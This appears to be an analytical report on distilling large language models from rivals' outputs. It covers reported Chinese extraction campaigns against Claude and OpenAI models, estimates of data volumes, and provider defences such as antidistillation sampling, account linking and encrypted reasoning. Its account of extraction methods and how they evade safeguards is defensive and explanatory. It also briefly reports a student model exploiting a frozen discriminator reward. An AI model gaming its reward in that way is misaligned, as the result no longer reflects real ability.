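Alibaba compared reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student that had already trained on teachers' responses and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6% in 17,920 chip-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. Pass@64 rose only with distillation, which fits the findings of Yue and colleagues. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same sequence, training on teachers' responses and then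 on-policy distillation, for small models that also interpret images.

A rival can't do this with most commercial teachers, because it requires token probabilities and a shared vocabulary, as other white-box methods do. Alibaba used its own larger Qwen3 models as teachers. A rival could improve its largest model with text from an outside teacher, then use that model to train its smaller ones without further requests to the outside teacher.

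### How far text alone can go

*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) sets out two requirements for on-policy distillation that works from text. The developer must get useful guidance from the teacher's responses and apply it to what the student is currently writing. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of responses meets only the first requirement, though *SODA* (2026) describes it as the standard baseline when only text is available.

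Ye and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft met both requirements in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* by adding a second model, called a discriminator. It learns to tell the teacher's responses from the student's, and its score is the student's reward in reinforcement learning. The discriminator has to keep learning as the student improves. When the researchers froze it, the student began to exploit its weaknesses after about 300 steps, writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens that looked little like the teacher's.

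The researchers collected 200,000 responses from GPT-5-Chat and used them for both this method and ordinary fine-tuning. GPT-4o then graded the students' answers to ordinary chat requests. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after fine-tuning and 52.1 after training with the discriminator, compared with 51.7 for GPT-5-Chat. On three other sets of requests, fine-tuning left this student's score unchanged or lower, while training with the discriminator raised it on all three.

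The method therefore improved the student more with the same number of teacher responses. But the untrained student already scored within 2 points of GPT-5-Chat, so this scale can't show much about differences in ability. A discriminator may also reward a response that sounds like the teacher but is wrong, the problem Gudibande and colleagues found with imitating ChatGPT. The Microsoft team didn't report mathematics or programming benchmarks, so its results don't show whether the method can teach reasoning.

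The teacher can also grade the student's current attempts directly, but then the number of requests grows with the number of attempts. Grading every attempt in a run as long as R1-Zero's, one at a time, would take about 5.3 million exchanges with the teacher. Reinforcement learning reduces how much a developer needs from a teacher only when the developer can check the answers itself.

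## What have rival developers collected, and did it help them?

Rival developers have probably made well over 100 million exchanges with American models to get training data, but nobody has published a measurement of how much this improved their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the largest count, attributing more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026. The accusers have given fairly specific evidence that several Chinese companies collected model outputs, but much less evidence of how the companies used them.

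### The accusations so far

The dispute began in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 and OpenAI accused it of taking hidden reasoning traces from OpenAI's models. Nathan Lambert calls this the most prominent case before 2026 in his Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* By February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported campaigns against their models. OpenAI described attempts to recreate its whole training pipeline, according to Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*.

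In September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI followed with an advisory, which SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes in detail. In the table below, Google's figure comes from Lawfare, and OpenAI's September figures come from Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. The exchange counts for individual companies come from Anthropic.

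| Date | Accuser | Accused | Volume | Skills sought | Evidence published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Not given | Reasoning | None |
| February 2026 | Google | Not named | 100,000 queries | Reasoning | The count |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers | Grounds for attribution |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Tool use, coding, data analysis, vision | Grounds for attribution |
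| February 2026 | Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | Coding, tool use | Grounds for attribution |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Alibaba | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks | Case description |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Moonshot | Over 23 million exchanges, May to July | Reasoning | Case description |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million exchanges, 14 days in July | Reasoning | Case description |
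| September 2026 | Anthropic | Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million exchanges, 17 days in June and July | Reasoning, cybersecurity | Case description |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Xiaomi | Over 400,000 exchanges, 20 days in March and April | Coding, conversation | Case description |
| September 8, 2026 | NSA, CISA, FBI | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.ai | Billions of tokens in millions of exchanges | Reasoning, coding, tool use | Lists of the models each company used |
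| September 30, 2026 | OpenAI | People linked to Moonshot | 16,000 requests at the peak | Hidden reasoning | Dates and counts |
| October 2026 | Anonymous sources | DeepSeek, Moonshot | Not given | Not given | None |

Anthropic's September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, compared with about 16.5 million in February. The two sets of counts cover different periods and companies, and Anthropic may have become better at finding such traffic, so collection may have grown less than the counts did. Even so, DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day in July, nearly six times the February figure for its whole campaign.

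### How good is the evidence of collection?

Anthropic explained in February how it had identified the three companies. It traced accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and it matched metadata from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the requests with the company's published product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. Anthropic also reported that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, but this adds little evidence because ordinary customers also switch quickly.

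Outsiders can't check any of this, because Anthropic has not published the underlying records. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with these companies and argued in its February post that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China. But a link to identifiable employees, if accurate, is strong evidence that a company was collecting outputs.

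The September report also contains evidence of training, because some developers used Claude to build their training systems. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, another Chinese developer, had Claude write its distillation software and launch and monitor training runs. Alibaba used Claude to help build tasks for reinforcement learning. Anthropic also states that traces from two Claude Opus models helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Such requests can show how a developer is using the data, but not whether the data improved the finished model.

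The totals for each company may be less exact than they look, because developers get access through shared intermediaries. Some accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

OpenAI has published less to support its accusation against Moonshot. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort, starting in early July, to extract hidden reasoning. The 16,000 requests came from more than 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and OpenAI later found related activity among more than 15,000 users. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI gave no success rate and did not say how many of the users were linked to Moonshot. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI offered no hard evidence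 for the connection.

The request count alone doesn't show how many usable traces were collected. If all of those requests had yielded one, the collection would have been almost as large as the 17,000-trace set that greatly improved a 32-billion-parameter student, but if most failed, it could have been smaller than the *s1* dataset.

### Problems with dates and sources

The government's advisory is more specific than OpenAI's statement, but some of its details are hard to reconcile. According to SecureWorld, the agencies describe a DeepSeek campaign that contributed to the training of V3 and R1 and drew on models including Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Grok 4 and several versions of GPT-4. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025 and the other newer models came later still. Of the models named, only the GPT-4 versions could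 have contributed to the original releases. The rest could have helped with the updated versions DeepSeek released afterwards.

The agencies also report that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had made the same accusation over the summer. According to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot's traffic went mostly to Opus, a different class of Claude model, and only one distillation case involved Fable or the related Mythos models. The government may have had other information, but the public accounts don't explain the difference.

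The October accusation has the least public support. The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied on outputs from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September. The report cited unnamed people with direct knowledge. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026), a Reuters story on the report, identified the resulting models as Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* points out that nobody has published server logs, account records or training data to support the claim.

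DeepSeek released its model on October 17, about six weeks after Astra came out, so it could have had time to train on Astra's outputs. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter student on a million traces takes roughly 7,900 chip-hours, or about eight hours on 1,000 chips, and a much larger student would take only days.

### What the accused companies and officials replied

DeepSeek's fullest answer to OpenAI is in its own paper on R1. The company says it trained R1's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add text from OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that some of the web pages contained many answers written by those models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek says the reasoning examples used later came from its own models. This account is plausible, because R1-Zero, built on the same base model, had already become strong at mathematics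 without any teacher traces. But it covers only a model from January 2025, not the exchanges that Anthropic reported in 2026.

Moonshot denied in July 2026 that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Moonshot's denial could be narrowly true even if Anthropic's account is correct. A company that trained its model mostly on its own data, and used Claude to grade or improve the rest, could reasonably say it had not created the model by distillation.

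The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six companies in the US advisory responded to a request for comment. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. The embassy had already dismissed a White House memo on the subject in April as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. The agencies wrote only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", not that the government directed them.

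Chinese officials were more measured in private. When US Commerce Department officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. This account comes from a US official quoted in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times. Reuters also reports that Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator what separates ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection.

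### Why similar outputs don't prove training

People often suspect distillation when a new model lays out its answers like an older one or gives the older model's name as its own. DeepSeek's reply shows one innocent way this can happen. The web now contains a lot of text from ChatGPT and other models, so a developer that trains on web pages will pick some of it up without querying those models.

A model can also inherit another's style without its developer ever querying the other model, because many public datasets contain traces from commercial or open models. Similar training methods can produce similar behavior too. R1-Zero learned to reconsider its steps through reinforcement learning alone. Two models that solve the same equation correctly will also often write nearly the same lines.

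How much a resemblance should count depends on how often it would appear without distillation. If $T$ means that a developer trained on outputs it had collected from the older model, and $S$ means that the two models' outputs look alike, then

$$P(T \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid T)\,P(T)}{P(S \mid T)\,P(T) + P(S \mid \text{not } T)\,P(\text{not } T)}$$

Suppose an investigator starts with a 50% probability that a model was distilled from an older one. If 90% of distilled models show the resemblance and 30% of other models do, finding it raises the probability to 75%. If the web has spread the older model's style so widely that 60% of other models show it, the probability rises only to 60%. These percentages are invented. Nobody knows the real ones, which is a large part of why it is hard to infer distillation from a resemblance.

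A 116-page paper summarised by the newsletter weijinresearch examines whether recent open models borrowed reasoning from three proprietary model families. The researchers found fairly strong indirect signs of this in the behaviour of two open models, but not more widely. They also state that distillation "cannot be causally proven" from such behaviour.

A lack of resemblance between student and teacher doesn't rule out distillation, either. When a developer uses the teacher only to grade the student's attempts, as DeepSeek reportedly did with Claude, the student has none of the teacher's text to imitate.

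### What Chinese researchers published themselves

The clearest evidence that Chinese developers train on American models' outputs comes from their own documents. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use.

In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples. Translation roughly doubled the number of examples without further requests to o1, though a translated solution contains no new mathematics. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the general appeal of this approach is getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

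This project was closer in size to the controlled experiments than to the campaigns in the table. Its 5,000 answers are five times as many as *s1* used and about a thirtieth of the smallest count Anthropic attributed to a company in February. The Shanghai researchers also warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

Other papers describe narrower uses. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring it before training smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026, researchers from the same Shanghai university and the food-delivery company Meituan described using plans written by GPT-4o to train a small model to coordinate several AI agents.

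None of this evidence shows a secret campaign. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, but The Straits Times notes that distillation is not illegal and is common elsewhere. In the documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation to get cheaper models into factories, but doesn't tell companies to distil American models.

### How many training examples are in 151 million exchanges?

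Rival developers made many of the reported exchanges for purposes other than collecting training examples. Zhipu made more than 3 million exchanges with Claude over ten days in June, mostly to clean up text it had already collected. Xiaomi had Claude reconstruct programming environments, tidy long conversations and judge answers. These uses can improve a dataset without adding a new example with each exchange.

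Other requests came from the developers' own customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and showed customers Claude's replies as if they came from Kimi. It saved at least some of these exchanges for training. DeepSeek did the same with selected users, so part of both companies' totals may come from serving customers as much as from collecting data.

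Attempts to obtain hidden reasoning also often fail. One developer sent more than 12,000 requests just to test which ones would reveal Claude's reasoning, and the vast majority did not.

The number of training examples is roughly

$$N = \frac{E \times c \times k}{m}$$

where $E$ is the number of exchanges, $c$ is the share meant to produce new examples, $k$ is the share of those that survive filtering, and $m$ is the number of requests needed for one example. Take Moonshot's 23 million exchanges, and suppose that $c$ and $k$ are both one half. If each example is a mathematics problem that takes one request, the result is 5.75 million examples. If each is a programming session of 50 requests, it is 115,000. Anthropic's published figures don't settle which is closer.

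The count can also be too low. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so a count of its own exchanges would miss that data. A provider's count also excludes data the developer collected from other providers.

### Lambert's estimate

Lambert has built datasets of this kind while helping to develop Olmo 3, an open model. In Interconnects, he concludes that Moonshot and MiniMax had enough data to meaningfully improve the later stages of their models' training. He assumes that each exchange in Anthropic's February report contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, so the two companies together would have collected 150 to 400 billion. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks a set ten times as large would be very reasonable.

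The total depends heavily on the assumed length of each exchange. DeepSeek's own distillation examples average 5,355 tokens, and at that length the 16.4 million exchanges would hold about 88 billion tokens. In programming sessions, each request usually repeats the earlier parts of the session, so counting the text of every request would count the same tokens many times.

MiniMax's collection was large by the standards of published research, even when its exchanges are grouped into sessions. If all 13 million exchanges came from programming sessions of 50 requests each, they would make 260,000 sessions, more than 30 times the roughly 8,000 trajectories in *Skywork-SWE*.

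If Lambert's assumption about the length of an exchange held for Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, they would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Developers use that much text for pretraining but need far less for fine-tuning, so either these exchanges were shorter than Lambert assumed or most of them never entered a training set.

By contrast, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek are barely enough for a substantial experiment, according to Lambert. He expects them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model and suspects that they came from a small team that most of the company didn't know about.

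Lambert's conclusion is reasonable for a near-frontier model that already reasons well, but it would be wrong for a small company starting from an ordinary open model. In the controlled experiments, 1,000 traces were enough to improve a strong student, but those students had never learned to reason at length. DeepSeek's next model would have started with that ability. At Lambert's assumed length, 150,000 exchanges would hold 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, which is hundreds of times the size of the *s1* set and not far below the 4.3 billion in DeepSeek's whole distillation set. However, some of those exchanges were grading or politically sensitive questions rather than reasoning traces.

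Lambert was responding to the February figures. Anthropic later reported 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks from a subsequent DeepSeek campaign, which weakens his argument about the company but not about the exchanges in the February figures.

### Was distillation the core of the strategy?

The three US agencies wrote that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disputed this, saying distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

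The best argument for the agencies' view is that the companies kept collecting outputs. They can measure whether the data improves their own models, and they would be unlikely to make tens of millions of exchanges, through accounts that Anthropic kept banning, if it didn't. This is a good reason to think the outputs were useful, but it doesn't show that they were central, since companies also pay for data that adds only a point or two on a benchmark.

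The agencies also say DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training V3 is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data acquired through distillation. DeepSeek had already stated in its report that the figure covers only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. At the illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, a billion tokens of output would cost $10,000, which would barely change the figure. The omission matters only if the cost of the data includes what OpenAI or Anthropic spent on building the teacher. SecureWorld notes that the agencies present no independent accounting.

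Lambert does not consider distillation a crucial factor in the later training of Chinese companies' models, because the best models now depend on large amounts of reinforcement learning. Most of the computation for this goes to the student model's own attempts, which another company's outputs can't replace. He still expects distillation to bring large gains when a developer wants a particular skill and has no training pipeline for it yet, and he sees paid access to a strong model as a substitute for chips that Chinese companies can't easily buy.

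The White House was more cautious than the agencies about the results. It stated in its April memo that models built through unauthorised distillation do not match the original, although they can appear to perform comparably at a fraction of the cost. Kratsios also argued that their abilities may not last as companies get better at detecting such campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The White House and agency statements are compatible, because distillation could be central to a company's strategy and still leave its models behind their teachers. Lambert adds that a student model can sometimes surpass its teacher. His example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which was for a time better than the larger Opus, partly, he believes, because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it.

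### What would measure the benefit?

Suppose a company collects 10 million exchanges, and its next model scores 10 points higher than its last one. The new model probably also has a better base, more reinforcement learning and more of the company's own data. The benefit of the exchanges is the new model's score minus the score it would have had without them, on the same computing budget. That difference could be most of the 10 points, or close to zero if the company could have obtained similar data from an open model. Lambert points out that it could even be negative.

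The number of exchanges doesn't show the difference either, because each additional exchange helps less as a dataset grows, and the gains also depend on the questions asked. Alibaba made more than six times as many exchanges as Moonshot between May and July, but that doesn't mean Qwen gained six times as much as Kimi.

Anthropic reports that it studied the effect itself and found that distillation can bring significant gains in coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also found that a distilled model can help someone gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. Anthropic gives no scores or sizes for the student models, so nobody can compare these results with published ones. The mixed results of the Qwen model trained only on mathematics make some transfer between subjects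 plausible.

A proper test would compare two copies of the same strong model, one trained with the collected data and one without it. DeepSeek has published such a comparison for data derived from its own R1, but none of the accused companies has published one for the exchanges that Anthropic and OpenAI describe.

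## Can a provider keep a rival below a useful amount?

A provider can probably stop a rival from collecting millions of reasoning traces, but has little chance of noticing one that needs only a thousand ordinary responses. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the data harvested from Claude by 90 to 99%. A rival's gains grow roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, so even a cut that large could leave it with much of the benefit. Attempts to make the outputs worse for training have mostly failed, or have made them worse for customers too.

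### Why the amount matters

A thousand requests can come from a few long programming sessions. Suppose a provider's customers send it 100,000 competition mathematics problems a day, and the daily total usually varies by about 3,000. Another 1,000 problems from a rival would fall within that variation, but another million would make that day's total 11 times as large.

Counting requests per account isn't enough to catch a rival that spreads its requests across many accounts. The three campaigns that Anthropic reported in February made over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, or roughly 670 each, so the average account's usage looked like an ordinary customer's. Anthropic saw the pattern only when it compared accounts and found variations of the same prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

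Hiding the traces also makes it easier to detect attempts to extract them, because a rival that wants Claude's full trace has to ask for it in an unusual way, which the provider may recognise from a single request. But a rival that needs only a thousand traces can get them from an open-weight model, and no commercial provider can prevent that.

### Making each output less useful

If a provider can't spot a small collection, its remaining option is to make every response worse as training data. Jiang compared nine ways of doing this. The teacher, Qwen3-14B with its long reasoning switched off, answered 10,000 prompts: 3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 general requests. Jiang altered the responses in a different way for each experiment and fine-tuned a new copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the result.

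The table shows the unprotected case and four of the nine defences. MT-Bench is a set of 80 conversations that another model grades from 1 to 10. The last column gives the teacher's MATH500 score after the same alteration, which measures the harm to customers.

| Defence | Student, MATH500 (%) | Student, HumanEval+ (%) | Student, MT-Bench | Teacher, MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | 78.4 |
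| Heaviest paraphrasing | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 72.2 |
| 30% of responses replaced by wrong ones | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 60.0 |
| Responses cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 68.2 |
| Working removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 12.6 |

Jiang divides each student's score by the score of the student trained on unaltered responses and averages the results over the three tests. On this measure, students scored 98% to 101% after paraphrasing and 98% after the provider corrupted 30% of the data. The only large effect was in mathematics, when the provider removed the working.

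The logarithmic rule would predict the weak effect of corruption. If the wrong responses taught the student nothing, corrupting 30% of the responses would be like removing 30% of the data, which would lower the student's score by under 3 points even at the steep rate of 17.4 points per tenfold increase in data. Customers would also get wrong answers to almost a third of their questions.

The result for paraphrasing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Jiang compares each student with the one trained on unaltered responses, not with the model before fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 67.8% on MATH500 after training on unaltered responses in Jiang's experiment, while Guha and colleagues measured 70.8% before any fine-tuning. The two teams may have tested it differently, but the student probably learned little mathematics from this teacher, so paraphrasing had little gain to remove.

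The result for removing the working, by contrast, probably overstates the protection. Deleting the working from a finished response shouldn't make a correct answer wrong, yet the teacher's score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. The deletion probably lost or garbled many of the answers, so the student would have trained on some broken examples as well as some that only lacked working. Commercial services hide the reasoning trace but usually leave worked steps in the final answer, which protects them less. When a similar student trained on R1's final answers, its MATH500 score fell by 10 points, compared with 36 when the working was removed.

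### Antidistillation sampling

Paraphrasing changes the words without regard to how they affect a student model. Antidistillation sampling, which researchers introduced in 2025, chooses words for their bad effect on training. The provider can't know which model a rival will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. For each possible next token, it estimates how much training on that token would harm the stand-in, and then adjusts the teacher's probabilities:

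$$P(v) \propto p(v)\,e^{\lambda\,\Delta(v)}$$

Here $p(v)$ is the teacher's ordinary probability for token $v$, $\Delta(v)$ is the estimated harm to a student, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence.

Suppose the teacher gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%, only the second would harm a student, and $\lambda\Delta = 2$. The second token's weight rises from 0.1 to $0.1 \times e^2 = 0.74$. Dividing by the new total of 1.64 gives it a probability of 45%. The teacher now often picks a token that it would normally rarely pick, and a long trace contains thousands of such choices.

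*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports that antidistillation sampling sometimes made a teacher switch languages in the middle of an English mathematics problem or insert meaningless fragments. In some cases the final answer was still right but the reasoning was incoherent, so checking only the answers would have missed the damage. Antidistillation sampling also has to run the stand-in model during generation, which makes every response more expensive.

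This defence suits a provider that returns full traces. The big American services already hide their traces, so they would have to apply it to the answers and summaries, which customers read.

### When the student adapts

Most tests of these defences assume that the rival trains on whatever it receives. *The Distillation Game* instead treats the problem as a contest. The provider alters its outputs to limit what a student can learn, while keeping them useful enough for customers, and the student responds by choosing how much weight to give each example. In symbols, the provider solves

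$$\min_{T}\ \max_{w}\ \text{skill}(T,w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{usefulness}(T) \ge u$$

where $T$ is the altered teacher, $w$ is the set of weights, and $u$ is the lowest quality that customers will accept. The inner maximum means that a defence counts as strong only if it still works against the student's best response.

On GSM8K and MATH, students that gave more weight to valuable examples recovered substantially more of the teacher's ability than passive students did, even against the best existing defences. Presumably a defence spoils some examples less than others, and the student gains by concentrating on the ones that are still useful.

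The same researchers designed Product-of-Experts, a defence that needs less compute and combines the teacher's probabilities with those of a stand-in student at each token. It looked clearly weaker than the compute-heavy defences against passive students, but the gap narrowed considerably against adaptive ones, and it left the reasoning more readable. Much of the compute-heavy defences' apparent advantage therefore came from testing them against passive students, which are unrealistically simple opponents.

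A defence also has to survive reinforcement learning, after which moderately altered traces regained their value in one experiment by Javaheri and colleagues.

A newer defence changes the style of the reasoning. In *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), the teacher wrote in a mixture of styles, and students trained on its traces did worse on GSM8K. They still did worse when DIPPER, an older paraphrasing program, reworded and reordered the traces first. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that students learn badly from text in a style they would rarely write. DIPPER is much weaker than a current language model, though, so the test is only modest evidence that the defence resists paraphrasing.

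Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that a defence against distillation can't be called effective without specifying the opponent's query budget, data budget and way of interacting with the service. They show that one such defence, antidistillation sampling, can count as a success or a failure depending on these assumptions. A defence that makes each trace half as useful may defeat a rival limited to a few thousand requests, but a rival with millions can compensate by collecting more traces.

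### Limiting the volume

The other approach is to limit how much a rival can collect. Anthropic looks for signs that separate accounts belong to one reseller network, then tries to identify the organisation behind them. Banning accounts one by one had worked badly. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts it had linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

Anthropic also trained programs called classifiers to estimate whether a request is an attempt to extract training data. If an account shows signs of resale or operating from an unsupported country, Anthropic can require its owner to prove their identity, and it bans the account if they fail. In February, it had already tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which were common routes for fraudulent accounts.

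These measures work better against larger collections. A rival may need only one account to collect a thousand responses, but collecting millions requires many accounts and payment methods, and each one gives the provider another chance to link the accounts.

How much a rival can collect also depends on how quickly the provider bans its accounts. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic reported that it often banned accounts within two hours of a campaign's start. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and at that rate two hours would yield about 250,000. A new campaign would probably start more slowly, and many of its requests would fail, but a quick ban can still come too late to stop a rival from collecting a few thousand exchanges.

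### What Anthropic measured in October

The 90 to 99% figure comes from Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on October 12, which calls the evidence early. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic counted the reasoning tokens that distillers extracted and found 10 to 100 times fewer than before. This measure is narrower than all the data harvested.

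Counting reasoning tokens makes sense if rivals want reasoning traces most. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic as calling the traces the most valuable kind of data for distillation. But the count leaves out final answers and summaries, so a 99% fall in extracted reasoning tokens doesn't mean a 99% fall in useful training data. A rival can still train on Claude's programs and records of its tool use, have Claude grade the rival model's attempts, or have a helper model write new reasoning from a summary.

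The count also includes only the extraction that Anthropic recognises, so it overstates the drop if some campaigns have become better at hiding. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* adds that a measurement on Anthropic's own platform can't show whether the distillers have given up or gone to another provider. Some of the safeguards were only about six weeks old when Anthropic published the figure. Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know how long they will work against new techniques, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

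Anthropic didn't measure the effect on any rival's model either. That has to be estimated from the controlled experiments.

### What a 90% cut costs a rival

Under the logarithmic rule, cutting a rival's data by 90% removes one factor of ten and cutting it by 99% removes two, whatever amount the rival started with. If the average trace length stays the same, a percentage cut in tokens is the same percentage cut in traces.

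Guha and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter students on datasets of different sizes, and their results show roughly what such cuts would do. On AIME 2024, the student trained on 92% fewer examples than the full 1.2 million still achieved 73% of the full dataset's gain, and the one trained on 99% fewer achieved 35%. At roughly 5.5 points per tenfold increase in data, a 32-billion-parameter student would lose only 5 or 6 points from a 90% cut and 11 from a 99% cut.

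A provider's safeguards may protect some skills much better than others. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the same 92% reduction in data removed 21 of the 28 points that the smaller student had gained. Programming is also one of the skills that the reported campaigns targeted most.

To push a rival below a useful amount, the provider has to remove a share of at least

$$1 - \frac{N_u}{N}$$

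where $N$ is the number of traces the rival would otherwise collect and $N_u$ is the smallest number that would help it. If the rival would collect a million and needs 100,000, a 90% cut is enough. If it needs only 1,000, the cut has to reach 99.9%. The two ends of Anthropic's range are also further apart than they look, since a 90% cut leaves ten times as much data as a 99% cut.

If a provider slows the rate of collection, the rival can also just collect for longer. At a tenth of the old rate, a dataset that took one week takes ten weeks. That is a serious delay in a field where a new model can appear every couple of months, but it isn't a permanent limit.

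The safeguards also don't remove the traces rivals already have. Suppose a rival holds 1.2 million traces and planned to collect the same number again. At 17.4 points per tenfold increase, doubling the set would add 5.2 points. If the safeguards cut the new traces by 90%, the rival would gain 0.7 points instead. They would therefore reduce this rival's gain by 4.5 points, compared with 17.4 for a rival starting from nothing. The loss could be larger if the new traces come from a much better teacher, because the old traces don't include its solutions to problems the old teacher failed.

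None of these estimates comes from a near-frontier student, which may lose less or more from the same cut.

### Moving to another provider

A rival can also replace the lost traces with traces from another company's model. Anthropic reports that Zhipu first tried to collect cybersecurity data from Claude Fable, then gave up because the model's safeguards had made the results worse. Zhipu's employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, specifically because they judged those models' safeguards weaker.

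The same may have happened on a larger scale in the autumn. According to IBTimes UK, the anonymous sources behind the report that DeepSeek and Moonshot trained on GPT-6 Astra also said that Anthropic's restrictions had pushed the Chinese developers towards OpenAI. The claim is plausible but unverified, like the rest of that report, and the developers might have wanted Astra's outputs anyway because the model was new and strong.

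Suppose a rival wants 10 million exchanges and Anthropic now lets through only 1 million. If the rival gets the other 9 million from a second provider, its total hasn't changed, even though Anthropic's leakage has fallen by 90%. The rival loses only whatever advantage Claude's outputs would have had over the second provider's as training data. Sharing technical indicators between companies, which Anthropic said in February it had begun, therefore matters more than any single company's figures.

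### What customers pay

Restrictions meant to stop rivals also burden legitimate developers. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains one of the main changes. Claude's reasoning reaches developers in encrypted form, and their software sends it back with each new request so that the model can continue its work. The service now returns an error if the earlier instructions, tools or messages have changed, which blocks a common method of exposing the hidden reasoning.

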